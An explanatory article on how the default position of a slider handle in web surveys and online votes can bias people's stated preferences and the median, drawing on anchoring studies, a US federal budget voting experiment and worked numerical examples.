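# Default slider positions and the bias they cause in the median of people's stated preferences

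## Sliders, default values and medians

A slider is an on-screen scale that a person answers by moving a handle along a line. Survey designers use sliders to ask how satisfied people are with their lives, or how much a government should spend on defence. The slider's default value is where the handle stands before the respondent touches it, and it can affect the answer. In an opinion survey, this effect is a measurement error. It becomes a political matter when the answers are votes and the group adopts the median, which is the middle vote when all the votes are sorted by size. After one vote on the US federal budget, with about 2,000 participants, the histograms of the answers peaked at the sliders' default values. Whether such a peak shifts the median depends on where the people in it would otherwise have placed their votes.

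### Four ways to ask for a number

A web designer can present a question such as "What percentage of the city's budget should go to parks?" with radio buttons, a row of small circles of which the respondent may select only one. Another option is a text box, where the respondent can type a number with any degree of precision but gets little sense of the range of possible answers. A slider is appealing mainly because it shows the range and still allows fine gradations.

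A slider also takes more hand movements than a radio button. Funke, Reips and Thomas (2011) explain in *Sliders for the Smart* that a respondent has to move the mouse pointer to the handle, press and hold the button, drag the handle to the chosen position and let go. A radio button takes one click. In their web experiment, run in December 2001, respondents took an average of 35.4 seconds to rate two product ideas with sliders and 15.8 seconds with radio buttons. The three researchers acknowledged that some of that gap may have been loading time for the Java program that drew the sliders, so the figures are a poor guide to present-day software, though sliders still require the extra movements.

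The fourth format, the visual analogue scale, looks almost the same as a slider, but the line starts without a handle and the respondent answers by clicking a point on it. It began on paper, in work that Hayes and Paterson published in 1921. Funke and Reips (2012), in *Why Semantic Differentials in Web-Based Research Should Be Made from Visual Analogue Scales*, used an online version 250 pixels long, with each pixel a possible answer. A cross appeared where the respondent clicked, and the respondent could move it by clicking elsewhere but not by dragging it.

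Once the respondent has answered, the two formats are hard to tell apart in a screenshot, and researchers often confuse them in print, as Funke (2016) complained in *A Web Experiment Showing Negative Effects of Slider Scales*. The looser usage is still common. For instance, *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Cloos, Siepe and colleagues, 2025) calls a 0–100 slider with a draggable marker a "visual analogue scale". The difference is crucial here because a line with no handle has no default value.

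### Why the handle starts somewhere

A text box can start empty and radio buttons can start unselected, but a visible slider handle has to be somewhere on the line. If that position is a valid answer, the form already contains an answer when it opens.

Web browsers build this in. WHATWG's *The input element*, a part of the standard that defines the web's page language HTML, lays down rules for each kind of input. The user may clear a number box. A group of radio buttons with none selected in advance stays that way until somebody selects one. For a slider, the browser must never let the user set an empty value. If the page's designer names no starting value, the browser uses

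default value = minimum + (maximum − minimum) / 2,

which is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Even a designer who does name a value may not get it. WHATWG gives the example of a slider from 0 to 100 that moves in steps of 20, with a specified start of 50. Since 50 is not one of the permitted steps, and 40 and 60 are equally near, the browser rounds upward and the handle starts at 60. The same standard describes the slider as a control for numbers whose exact value is unimportant. That description suits a volume control rather better than a ballot.

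Designers can get round the rule with extra programming that either hides the handle until the first click or uses an off-scale start, which places the handle outside the range of valid answers until the respondent moves it. Funke, Reips and Thomas suspected that even an off-scale handle might influence answers. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (DeCastellarnau, 2017), a review of research on survey scales, lists the starting position as an open difficulty, along with the related problem of recognising people who never answered. The review could cite only one study of how the starting position affects data quality.

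### Anchoring

Psychologists had reason to expect trouble from starting values well before sliders appeared on web pages. Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number on a later numerical judgment, and the classic demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to give an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in groups that started from 10 and 45 in groups that started from 65.

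The starting numbers were arbitrary and 55 points apart, and the median estimates differed by 20 points, just over a third of that gap. Payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Because Tversky and Kahneman reported medians, a few very suggestible participants could hardly have produced the 20-point difference, though they could have shifted an average a long way.

People presumably know their own preferences better than they know facts about the United Nations, so an arbitrary number might sway their preferences less. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, examined whether such numbers affect the prices people will pay. In the best-known experiment, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in 2003, students turned the last two digits of their Social Security numbers into a dollar price. They said whether they would buy a product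 at that price, and then stated the most they would pay, with real money at stake. Students with higher digits stated higher amounts. Replications disagreed: one team found the effect for five of six products, another for none of six. Yoon and colleagues ran three further experiments, pooled them with the earlier data and concluded that the effect is real but varies in size. They found no sign that selective publication had produced it. The effect was stronger when the anchors fell within the range of amounts people were inclined to give anyway, as a slider's default value often does.

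Weber and Röseler (2025) call the anchoring effect very robust but say its psychological mechanism is still not fully clarified. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the given number, adjust it in the right direction and stop too soon. This could apply to sliders, since a respondent who drags a handle does start at one number and move towards another. But the effect could be weaker or stronger with a slider than in the wheel experiment. It could be weaker because Tversky and Kahneman made their participants compare the wheel's number with the truth before answering, whereas a slider user may pay no attention to where the handle starts. It could be stronger because dragging a handle a long way takes some effort, while naming a number far from the wheel's takes none. The wheel experiment is therefore good evidence that starting values can shift judgments, but it doesn't show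 how large the shift is for a particular slider.

### Four reasons for an answer at the default

If a slider runs from 0 to 100 with a default value of 50, a respondent's recorded value of 50 could have come about in at least four ways.

A respondent may leave a slider at its default of 50 because they agree with it. A person's ideal value is the value they would state if the interface had no influence, so in this case the ideal value is 50 and the record is correct. Round defaults will collect many such answers because people tend to round on long numerical scales, often to multiples of 5, as DeCastellarnau notes in a review. Someone whose feeling is nearer 48 or 52 might well have typed 50 into an empty box.

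A respondent may also leave the slider at its default because they are indifferent within a range. If any value between 40 and 60 would suit them and the handle starts in that range, they have no reason to move it. Their answer doesn't misrepresent them, but the page's designer chose the exact figure. In a vote, that figure counts as much as one from someone who cares a great deal.

The respondent may also have skipped the question, which a text box would record as item nonresponse (no answer) but a slider often records as 50. In the experiment by Funke and colleagues, the program submitted the middle category for anyone who went to the next page without moving the handle. The widely used survey program LimeSurvey can still record the default value as the answer when a participant submits a mandatory question without moving the slider, according to the *Slider default* page of its manual.

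Finally, the default may have pulled the respondent away from a different ideal value, say 70. This can happen through anchoring or, as Funke and colleagues mention, because respondents read the handle's position as a hint about the typical or desired answer. The pull may be complete, leaving the answer at 50, or partial, with the respondent moving the handle but stopping at 62. Partial pulls are harder for an analyst to detect. Complete pulls add to a visible spike of answers exactly at the default, but an answer pulled from 70 to 62 looks the same as one from a respondent whose ideal value is 62.

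Nobody can tell from the recorded number alone which of these histories produced it, yet they call for different treatment. An analyst should keep the answer of the person who agrees, discard the skipped one and, if possible, correct the pulled one. What to do with the indifferent person's answer depends on whether one thinks indifference should count as a vote. It would help to know which respondents left the slider untouched, neither moving nor clicking it, but this would not fully separate the histories, since any of the four can end with the handle where it began. Knowing what each person would have answered from another starting point would be more informative. If the handle had started at 20, the person who agrees with 50 would still have moved it to 50, while the person who skipped would have been recorded as 20. A survey with a single default value does not provide this comparison.

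Some evidence suggests that lack of effort accounts for part of the bias defaults cause. *Incentives in Surveys* (2020) used default answers in a questionnaire and measured the resulting bias. Incentives reduced it only on questions about well-being, which people answered quickly, and mainly by getting participants to think more about their answers. Without defaults, incentives did not affect data quality. By contrast, payment did not help in the wheel of fortune experiment. One possible explanation is that survey defaults bias the answers of people who barely try as well as those who try but stop adjusting too soon, and that payment mostly affects the first group.

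A default does not always attract answers. Funke and colleagues found that fewer people chose the middle of a seven-point scale with sliders than with radio buttons, even though the slider handles started there and unmoved sliders counted as middle answers. For one product idea, 10.5% of slider users ended at the middle, compared with 15.8% of radio-button users; for the other, the figures were 11.6% and 21.0%. Respondents may have thought that the middle was not a valid choice until they had moved the handle, or they may have felt obliged to lean one way or the other, but the study could not determine which. Some people whose ideal value was the middle seem to have moved off it, so a histogram without a spike at the default does not prove that the default had no influence.

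### The median

Five members of a club vote on how much to spend on a party. Their votes are $10, $20, $30, $50 and $90. The median is $30, with two votes below it and two above. (With an even number of votes, the median is usually the point halfway between the middle two.) The mean, which is the sum of the votes divided by the number of voters, is $40.

If the member who wants 90 exaggerates and votes 900, the mean jumps to 202, but the median stays at 30 because the vote is still above it. With the other four votes fixed at 10, 20, 30 and 50, the fifth member cannot push the median outside the range from 20 to 30. Any vote of 30 or more leaves it at 30, and any lower vote brings it down, which is the opposite of what this member wants. The member therefore gains nothing by exaggerating and can do no better than an honest vote of 90.

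That is the main reason for a group to set a quantity by the median when its members disagree and some might overstate their case. The median is also arguably what the majority wants, if each member prefers outcomes closer to his or her own figure. The members at 10, 20 and 30 would all vote against a proposal to spend 35 instead of 30, and a cut to 25 would fail by the same margin.

This protection works against extreme votes from a few people. A default value affects the vote differently because everyone who uses the same ballot, including people whose votes lie in the middle, starts from the same handle position. If the member who wants 30 drags the handle up from zero and stops at 27, while the others vote as before, the club spends 27.

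## A vote on the US federal budget

Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017) ran the budget vote on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. In *Collaborative Optimization for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, they tested whether a large group could settle several amounts of money at once without leaving the decision to a committee. Participants answered with sliders, but the researchers took up the slider's default value only after plotting the answers. They varied many things in the experiment but never the default where the histograms of those answers peaked, which limits what the experiment can show about defaults.

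### Two ways to vote

More than 4,000 people took part, including those in the pilot studies, and about 2,000 of them were in the main experiment. They voted on four large items of the federal budget: national defence; healthcare; transportation, science and education; and the individual income tax. Because a government sets tax rates rather than tax receipts, voters had to imagine all rates going up or down in proportion. The page also showed the resulting deficit.

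The researchers could not tell from barely moved sliders whether someone had done the work, so they admitted only Americans with a high approval rate and more than 500 completed tasks. More than 80% of workers earned a bonus for justifying their choices well.

One group of about 200 voted by full elicitation, in which each voter states an ideal value for every item and can move the slider's handle as far as they like. Each slider ran from $0 to twice the item's 2016 budget amount and started at the 2016 amount, the midpoint. The page also displayed the percentage difference from the 2016 amount, which was 0% for an untouched slider. Voters then used a second set of sliders, which ran from 0 to 10 and started at 5, to give a weight to each item and to the deficit. The weight showed how much they cared that actual spending be close to the amount they had chosen.

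The other nine groups, also of about 200 people each, used a method called iterative local voting. Each voter sees the current proposal and may change it by a limited amount, without having to name an ideal budget. Later voters start from the changed proposal. For example, if the proposal for defence is $600 billion and the limit is $20 billion, a voter who wants $700 billion moves it to $620 billion, one who wants $500 billion moves it to $580 billion, and one who wants $605 billion moves it to $605 billion.

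Although the method never asks for an ideal value, it can find the median of everyone's ideal values. Let x be the current proposal and r the limit. If few voters have ideal values within r of x, the average change per vote is roughly

r × (share of voters who want more than x − share who want less than x).

When 60% want more and 40% want less, the proposal rises by 0.2r per vote on average. At the median the two shares are equal, so the proposal has no tendency to rise or fall. A voter who wants $2,000 billion raises the proposal by the same $20 billion as a voter who wants $700 billion, so extreme opinions get no extra influence here either.

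The limit has to shrink as the vote goes on, or the proposal would jump around the median forever. In the theory, the limit for voter number t is r₀/t, where r₀ is the first voter's limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the proposal can reach the median from any starting point. The sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is finite, so the random jumps die out.

In the pilots, though, the first few voters moved the proposal so far that there were not enough later voters to bring it back. For the main experiment, the researchers collected ten votes at a time and moved the proposal to the average of those votes. They also lowered the limit only about once every 60 votes, to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original size.

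The researchers tested three ways of applying the limit across several items. With a limit of $10 billion, a cap on the sum of the changes (L¹) would let a voter move defence alone by $10 billion, or all four items by $2.5 billion each. A cap on the sum of the squared changes (L²) would allow a change of $10 billion to one item or $5 billion to each of the four. Per-item limits (L∞) would allow a change of $10 billion to every item at once. The researchers randomly assigned workers to groups, with three groups under each rule.

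The starting position did vary in iterative voting, where each of these nine groups worked on two proposals that began from different amounts. The researchers used three sets of starting amounts and gave each group two of them, so any two groups under the same rule had one set in common.

One group under each rule also did the full elicitation afterwards, for extra pay. In total, about 800 people stated ideal values on sliders that started at the 2016 amounts, and about 600 of them had just finished an iterative vote.

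Full elicitation took longer than iterative voting, even though iterative voters had two proposals to consider, but all the median times were a matter of minutes. Of the three iterative methods, per-item limits were the quickest to understand and use, and the cap on squared changes took the longest to use. Since people read the instructions for full elicitation faster than the others, Garg and colleagues concluded that the hard part was working out one's ideal amounts and weights. The comparison is a little unfair to full elicitation, because its voters had nine sliders to consider, four for amounts and five for weights, against eight in an iterative vote, and a group that only wants medians could drop the weights. Still, if people do find it hard to name an ideal amount, they have one more reason to leave the slider at its default.

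### Peaks at the 2016 amounts

On every item, the histogram of stated amounts had its largest peak at the slider's default value. Its shape also changed abruptly there, which Garg and colleagues likened to a phase shift. They took this as a sign that the default strongly anchored voters and warned that anchoring "could systematically bias the medians".

The charts show roughly how many people were in the peaks. In the same team's 2019 version, *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, the vertical axes end at between 140 and 250 voters. The tallest bars therefore probably held about 15% to 30% of the roughly 800 answers. Each bar covers a range of amounts, so some of these voters may have moved the handle slightly.

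Voters often raised a weight above the default of 5 but rarely lowered one below it. This makes a voter's weights look more even than they might otherwise be, because someone who uses only the upper half of the scale cannot give one item more than twice the weight of another. In the iterative votes, under all three kinds of limit, people put a larger share of their total movement into their favourite items than their stated weights would suggest.

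The rules explain part of this contrast. A cap on the sum of the changes encourages people to use the whole allowance on one item, even if they care about it only slightly more than the rest. But the movements were also less even than the weights when each item had its own limit, which gives voters no such reason to concentrate on one item.

Garg and colleagues suspected anchoring here too, but they also thought voters may have believed that high weights would make their opinions count for more. That would have been a mistake, because any sensible way of counting would either ignore the weights or normalise them by dividing each one by the voter's total. After normalisation, five weights of 10 become 0.2 each, as do five weights of 5. The researchers suggested adding a "normalize" button, or normalising the weights automatically as the voter moves the sliders, so that voters could see that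 raising every weight gains them nothing.

A simpler possibility is that many voters really did care about all four items more than the middle of the scale implies. The researchers had picked these items partly because they are among the most discussed in American politics.

Normalising would remove the reason to exaggerate, but not the default. If a voter who cares only about healthcare raises its weight to 10 and leaves the other four at 5, healthcare gets 10 out of 30, a third of the total. To give it the whole total, the voter would have to lower the other four sliders to zero. For sliders in general, the researchers proposed a more direct remedy: providing no default value. They did not test it, though other researchers have since compared designs of this kind.

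### Four reasons for a peak in the same place

Each slider's default value was the 2016 amount, which was also the midpoint of the line, the government's current policy, and the point at which the page showed a change of 0%. Any of these could have attracted answers, and since nobody varied the default, the histograms cannot separate their effects. Voters would aim for 0% wherever the handle started if they thought the defence budget was about right, or if they had no idea what defence should cost and assumed the government had some reason for the present figure.

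The abrupt change in shape is no better evidence of anchoring. Current policy separates people who want to spend more from people who want to spend less. If most voters want more money for education and very few want less, the histogram will drop steeply just below the 2016 amount, even if everyone types their answer into an empty text box.

The researchers could have separated the effect of the slider handle's starting position from the effects of the other three by starting the handle at three quarters of the 2016 amount for half of the voters and leaving the line and the percentages unchanged.

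The weights are less ambiguous in this respect because no current policy sets how much a person cares about healthcare, so 5 was only the default and the midpoint. If people did cluster at 5 because the handle started there, they may have done the same with the amounts. But the possible exaggeration makes it hard to say how many voters would have chosen a weight below 5 on a neutral form.

Indifference could also explain part of the peaks, and the iterative votes provide some evidence of it. When each item has its own limit, moving one item does not restrict how far a voter can move the others, so a voter whose ideal value is out of reach should go all the way to the limit. Many did not, and a large share hardly moved. To check whether this was carelessness, the researchers looked at workers whose written explanations were at least the median length of 197 characters. Only about 40% of these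 workers moved an item as far as allowed when it was far from their ideal value.

People moved further on the items they cared about more. When they were far from their ideal value, they used an average of 74% of the allowance on the two items they weighted most heavily and 61% on the two they weighted least. A difference this large would occur by chance about 13 times in 1,000 if importance had no effect. Garg and colleagues concluded that voters can name a single ideal value when asked, but are fairly indifferent over a potentially large range around it.

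That conclusion seems plausible, but the averages limit it somewhat. If people used 61% of the allowance on average, at most about 43% of them can have used less than a tenth of it. It is also hard to tell indifference from the pull of the handle. Someone might want $700 billion but find the proposal at $600 billion and be allowed to raise it only to $620 billion. If they stop at $608 billion, they could be nearly content with that amount, but a partial pull would produce the same result. The researchers also judged who was "far" from an ideal value by the amounts people stated on the sliders with the 2016 default, so any bias in those amounts affects the measure of indifference.

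If the indifference is nevertheless real, some of the people in the peaks were content with the 2016 amount and might also have left the slider alone if it had started at a somewhat different amount.

### Anchoring or attachment to current policy

People often prefer things as they are. Samuelson and Zeckhauser named this tendency status quo bias in 1988 and thought anchoring might be the best explanation for it. In *Is Status Quo Bias Explained by Anchoring?*, a University of Mannheim study, Bernecker (2014) tried to measure how much of the bias anchoring could produce. Respondents typed their answers, so the study shows how current policy can affect stated preferences without a slider.

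In the largest of three surveys, members of a representative German panel stated how much the state should spend per person each year on the performing arts. One group got no further information. A second group learned that the state was spending about €33 and said whether it should spend less, the same or more. Those who chose less or more then typed an amount. A third group, who weren't told about current spending, typed the last two digits of their phone number, said whether the state should spend less than, exactly or more than that many euros, and then gave an amount in the same way. Phone digits contain no information about the arts, so any clustering of answers around them must come from anchoring.

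Without information, people gave answers from €0 to €699, and €0, €50 and €100 were popular choices. In the group that knew about the €33, no answer was above €75, and the average was €33.08. The phone digits also affected the answers. The fifth of people with the lowest digits preferred to spend €22 on average, and the fifth with the highest preferred €72.

The table shows how many people in each group answered close to the relevant number, which was the €33 for the first two groups and the person's own digits for the third. The last column is Bernecker's estimate of how much of the clustering around current policy could come from anchoring alone. It subtracts the share in the group without information from the share in each of the other two groups, then divides the phone group's result by the result for the group that knew current spending.

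| Distance from the number | No information | Knew current spending | Own phone digits | Share that anchoring could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | 0% | 37.6% | 13.5% | 36% |
| Within 10% | 4.5% | 41.6% | 15.6% | 30% |
| Within 30% | 5.6% | 55.6% | 30.5% | 50% |
| Within 50% | 10.7% | 65.2% | 44.3% | 62% |

Bernecker sums this up as about one half. The first row is the most relevant to a spike at the default, though, and its figure is closer to a third. Anchoring and attachment to current policy might also reinforce each other or overlap when both are present. The study could not show whether they do, so neither figure is a true division of the effect into parts.

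More than a third of the people who knew current spending gave that amount, or very nearly, without any slider. That is probably a larger share than in the tallest bars of the US budget vote. Peaks like those in the budget vote could therefore appear without a slider handle, although the tasks were different and most Germans presumably have only a vague idea of what their state spends per person on theatre. The phone digit result is evidence against the opposite conclusion, that the peaks reflected only policy preferences. If meaningless digits affect how much people want the state to spend, a slider handle could well affect it too.

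Another test in the same survey shows that not every number has this effect. Some participants first had to copy 33, 66 or 99 from a picture, as in a CAPTCHA. Their average preferred spending afterwards was €72.85, €70.43 and €69.62 respectively, with no sign of a pull towards the copied number. Nobody had asked them to compare that number with public spending. Slider users aren't asked for a comparison either, but the handle is already on the scale they use to answer.

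Lergetporer, Rittmannsberger and colleagues asked a representative sample of German adults of voting age to estimate government spending in several areas, and randomly varied the number that people saw for one of them. This anchor also affected estimates in related areas and, to some extent, what people wanted the government to do. People still ranked the areas in the same order from most to least expensive. If preferences behave similarly, each of the four defaults on a budget page could affect answers for the other items, and voters could still be right about which item should get the most even if their amounts were off.

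Strong opinions can overcome a starting point. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (Gelauff and Goel, 2023), whose second author also worked on the federal budget vote, describes a 2020 online exercise in which the city of Austin, Texas, invited residents to redistribute its budget among eleven services. Residents started from current spending and changed it in steps of $250,000. They could not cut any service by more than 5%, and the total had to stay the same. During the exercise, police officers in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and responses rose from fewer than 100 a day to more than 1,000. The new participants overwhelmingly wanted to cut the police budget, and the combined result lowered it by 3%, so starting from current spending evidently did not stop them from choosing a cut. But they had chosen to take part during a national protest, and paid workers dealing with four budget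 items in a few minutes probably care less. We also can't tell from the result whether some residents would have cut more if they had started from a lower figure.

### Where the two methods met

Comparing the two ways of voting gives the best evidence on the size of the bias in the federal budget vote. Three separate groups of people voted iteratively on six proposals with per-item limits, from three different sets of starting amounts. All six proposals quickly converged and stayed together. The other limits did worse. With a cap on the sum of the changes, even two proposals that the same people had worked on did not always converge. With a cap on the squared changes, such pairs did converge, but the three groups settled at two different results for each item.

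Proposals can seem to settle merely because the limits get smaller. To rule this out, Garg and colleagues divided each change by the limit in force at the time and averaged these values over 30 voters in a row. If the voters' changes cancel out, the average is close to zero. It fell towards zero for nearly all items and proposals, so the researchers thought more votes would probably not have changed the results.

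They then compared the six proposals with the medians from the separate group that had done only full elicitation. The final amounts were almost exactly the same as the medians for defence, for income tax, and for transportation, science and education, but not for healthcare.

This comparison can reveal a pull towards the slider's starting position because the two methods started the handles in different places. Full elicitation always started them at the 2016 amounts, while iterative voting started them at the current proposal, which began somewhere different for each set and kept changing. According to the researchers, anchoring to the current proposal would only slow the vote down, provided it affects voters similarly. So if the 2016 default had pulled the full-elicitation medians a long way, those medians should have been closer to the 2016 amounts than the iterative results were. On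 three of the four items, there was no visible gap between the two methods' results.

The match is evidence against a large bias on the three items, but it cannot rule out a bias of a few per cent. The charts that show the match span about $600 billion for each item, so a difference of $15 billion, though large in a budget, would take up only one fortieth of the height and be hard to see. Each median also came from only about 200 people. With a sample of that size, the median can easily fall anywhere between the 43rd and 57th percentiles of the answers that the whole population would give.

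The comparison also cannot detect a bias that both methods share. The iterative voters also saw the percentage difference from the 2016 budget, so any attachment to current policy could have pulled both groups' answers toward that budget equally. This helps isolate the handle's effect, because the shared attachment cancels out.

Another weakness is that iterative voting arrives at the medians only under certain assumptions. The simplest is that a voter's opinion on one item does not depend on the amounts for the others, apart from a fixed dislike of each extra dollar of deficit. Garg and colleagues took the match between the two methods as a sign that this assumption holds, so the same match is not fully independent evidence that the medians were right. Two errors could have cancelled each other out, though that would be quite a coincidence on three items.

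The researchers mentioned bias in full elicitation only as a possible cause of the healthcare gap. A default effect would put the full-elicitation median closer to the 2016 amount than the iterative result is, whereas chance could move it in either direction. Voters' healthcare preferences might also depend on the deficit, which would violate the assumption that the items are separate.

If the default moved the median for healthcare, there must be a reason it apparently did not move the medians for the other three items, which also had their largest peaks at the default. The heights of the peaks cannot settle this, because they do not show how the people in them would have voted without the default.

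## When a default moves the median

A default can shift the median only by moving answers from one side of the median to the other. In a constructed example, we choose the ideal values ourselves, so we can see when this happens.

Suppose a city asks voters how much to spend on parks, as a percentage of current spending. Their ideal values are spread evenly from 60 to 180, so every stretch of 12 points contains a tenth of the voters. The true median, which the city would get if the interface had no influence, is 120, and so is the mean. Every slider starts at 100, the current level. One third of the voters want less than that and two thirds want more. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and real opinions are rarely spread so evenly.

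### Untouched sliders

Suppose a share e of voters leave the slider untouched, whatever their ideal value, and everyone else answers accurately. If there are 100 voters and e is 10%, ten answers are at the default of 100 and the other 90 are spread evenly from 60 to 180. Fifty answers must lie below the median. The ten untouched sliders are among those 50, so only 40 of the other 90, rather than half, have to lie below it. Forty out of 90 is 44.4%, so the median is 44.4% of the way from 60 to 180, which is 113.3.

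In general, write F(m) for the share of ideal values below m. As long as the reported median m is above the default,

e + (1 − e) × F(m) = 1/2, so F(m) = (1/2 − e) / (1 − e).

With 20% of sliders untouched, F(m) is 37.5% and the reported median is 105. With 25% untouched, F(m) is one third and the median is 100, which is the default. The median stays at 100 no matter how many more people leave their sliders alone. If 40% do, 20 of the 100 voters answer below 100, 40 answer exactly 100 and 40 answer above it, so the middle vote is still 100.

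The share at which the default captures the median depends only on q, the share of ideal values below the default:

e = (1/2 − q) / (1 − q).

Here q is one third, which gives 25%. If 45% of the voters wanted less than the default, it would be enough for 9% of the sliders to be left untouched. If only 20% wanted less, it would take 37.5%. For a default above the true median, q is the share of ideal values above the default. A default close to the true median therefore needs fewer untouched sliders to become the reported median, but it also shifts the result less.

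The mean moves much less. An untouched slider records 100 instead of the person's ideal value, and ideal values average 120, so the mean is 120 − 20e. When e is 20%, the mean is 116, which is a drop of 4 points, while the median has dropped 15.

### Why a robust statistic fails here

The median can shift when many false answers fall on the same side. It withstood the exaggerated vote in the club's decision about its party because it limits the effect of how far off a false answer is.

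Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) proved in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* that if a share e of the answers is false, and the false answers can take any value, the median can go no lower than the point with a share (1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e)) of the true values below it. The expression for untouched sliders is the same. If saboteurs cast 20% of the votes on the parks budget and all voted for zero, the median would be 105, the same as when 20% of the voters leave their sliders at 100.

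The two cases give different medians only after the median has reached the default. With 30% of the votes at zero, the median falls to 94.3, but with 30% of sliders left at the default of 100, it stops at 100 because untouched sliders cannot move the median past the default.

The median does worse than the mean in this example because opinions are so spread out. Few voters have ideal values near 120, so the untouched sliders shift the median a long way. If the ideal values ranged only from 110 to 130, with 20% of sliders untouched, the median would be 117.5 and the mean would still be 116. Using the median therefore gives some protection against the default's bias when voters largely agree, but less when they are divided.

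In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) propose producing the same effect on purpose in online votes where some accounts are fake and some real members don't vote. They add artificial votes for the status quo before taking the median, which makes it harder for fake accounts to push the group into a change its members don't want. They proved that this gives the same result as deleting an equal number of the most extreme votes on the side of the median away from the status quo and taking the median again, unless the result would move past the status quo, in which case the status quo wins. In the parks vote, 20 untouched sliders among 100 therefore have the same effect as removing the 20 highest of the other 80 budgets, which leaves budgets from 60 to 150 with a median of 105.

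Meir and colleagues also ask whether real voters who all agreed could still get any result they wanted. With no fake accounts, they can as long as the added votes are fewer than the votes people cast, which for sliders means that fewer than half are untouched. When between 25% and 50% of sliders are untouched, the active voters in the parks example could outvote the default but don't, because they disagree. A group might reasonably want such a bias towards the status quo, but it would presumably want to choose how strong the bias is, and with sliders that depends on how many people don't move the handle.

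The calculation so far assumes that people with high and low ideal values are equally likely to leave the slider alone. If all ten untouched sliders out of 100 belonged to people who wanted more than 120, the median would fall to 108 instead of 113.3. If they all belonged to people who wanted less than 120, the median wouldn't move, since their ideal values were already below it. To estimate the bias, an analyst would therefore need to know how many of the untouched sliders belonged to each group, as well as the total.

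### Partial pull

Now let everyone move the handle but stop a quarter of the way short. Someone who wants 180 stops at 160, and someone who wants 60 stops at 70. The order of the voters stays the same, so the person in the middle is still the one who wants 120, and that person answers 115. If k is the fraction by which people fall short, then

reported median = (1 − k) × true median + k × default.

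A partial pull leaves no spike at the default. The answers are spread evenly from 70 to 160, and without knowing people's ideal values, nobody could tell them from accurate votes by people with milder opinions.

*Robustness of voting mechanisms to external information in expectation* (Chen and Finocchiaro, 2024) applies the same formula to elections between candidates. Each voter has a score for every candidate, and outside information such as a poll moves those scores a fixed fraction of the way towards its own. In one example, a voter scores three candidates at 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. Outside information that scores them at 0, 0.5 and 0.5, with a weight of one tenth, changes the voter's scores to 0.45, 0.455 and 0.095, so the vote switches to the second candidate. A voter with a clear favourite would not have switched. When people vote by giving a number, however, even a slight pull towards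 the default changes the answer of everyone whose ideal value differs from it.

Chen and Finocchiaro found that such a pull can raise voters' total satisfaction with the winner. Satisfaction rises on average if the outside information roughly matches the electorate's average preferences, and generally falls if the information ranks the candidates in the reverse order. A ballot that names one candidate leaves out how much the voter likes the others, and good outside information can make up for some of what is missing. In the parks vote, a pull can't improve the result if people's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance between the result and their ideal value, because the true median already makes the total distance as small as possible. The loss is modest, though, with the average distance rising from 30 points when the city spends 120 to 33.3 points when the result lands on the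 default of 100.

In their model, the default pulls every voter equally strongly. If the pull varies between people, the median is distorted more. If half of the voters, regardless of their ideal values, stop halfway and the other half answer accurately, the average shortfall is still a quarter, but the median is 113.3 instead of 115. If a quarter of the voters don't move the slider at all and the rest answer accurately, the average shortfall is again a quarter, but the median is 100. The mean is 115 in all three cases. A small number of people who ignore the slider can therefore distort the median more than a mild pull on everyone.

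### Snapping to the default

Some people are content with any amount close to their ideal value, and the federal budget experiment gave some evidence of this. Suppose everyone whose ideal value is within 10 points of the default chooses the default, which we can call snapping, and everyone else answers accurately. All the voters between 90 and 110, a sixth of the total, now answer 100. The histogram has a large spike at 100, but the median is still 120 because the people who snapped wanted less than 120 and still answer below it.

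The default doesn't change the median until the people who snap to it include some from the other side of the median. If everyone within 20 points settles on 100, the median stays where it was. If everyone within 21 points does, a little over half of the answers are at or below 100 and none lie between 100 and 121, so the median drops straight to 100. Indifference can therefore have no effect over a wide range, and then a small increase in it lets whoever chose the default determine the result.

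### What a histogram can tell

The table sets these cases side by side. All of them have the same ideal values and the same default.

| What voters do | Answers at exactly 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers accurately | almost none | 120 | 120 |
| A sixth leave the slider untouched | 16.7% | 116.7 | 108 |
| A quarter leave the slider untouched | 25% | 115 | 100 |
| Everyone stops a quarter of the way short | almost none | 115 | 115 |
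| Those within 10 points settle on the default | 16.7% | 120 | 120 |

The height of the spike at the default is a poor guide to the bias in the median. Two of the cases have a spike of 16.7%, and the median is 12 points too low in one and correct in the other. The median can also be biased when there is no spike, because answers pulled only part of the way toward the default shift the median without piling up at the default.

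The bars next to the spike are more informative. When people snap to the default, they leave gaps on both sides of it, here from 90 to 100 and from 100 to 110. If the gaps end well before the median, the people who snapped probably did not affect it. People who leave the slider untouched would have chosen values across the whole range, so every other bar shrinks by the same proportion and no gap appears. But a spike without gaps could also come from people who want current spending to continue, in which case the median is right. Histograms with wide bars, like those from the federal budget vote, may also hide the gaps.

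An analyst who trusts the answers away from the default can put limits on the error. Suppose a sixth of the sliders are untouched and the reported median is 108. If everyone in the spike wanted 100 or less, 108 is correct. If they all wanted much more, the true median is 132. The true median must lie between these two values, and a larger electorate would not narrow the range. Altschuler and colleagues note more generally that even unlimited data cannot identify the true median exactly when nobody knows which answers are false. If the default also pulled other answers partway toward it, the limits would be wrong, because the answers away from the default would be inaccurate too.

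If the true median equals the default, none of these habits moves it. For example, if the ideal values range from 40 to 160 with a median of 100, and the default is still 100, the result is 100 even if nine tenths of the voters leave their sliders alone. This is because moving a vote from either side onto the median never changes the median. So when a reported median falls exactly on the default, either the default captured it or there was no bias, and only a vote with other starting positions could show which.

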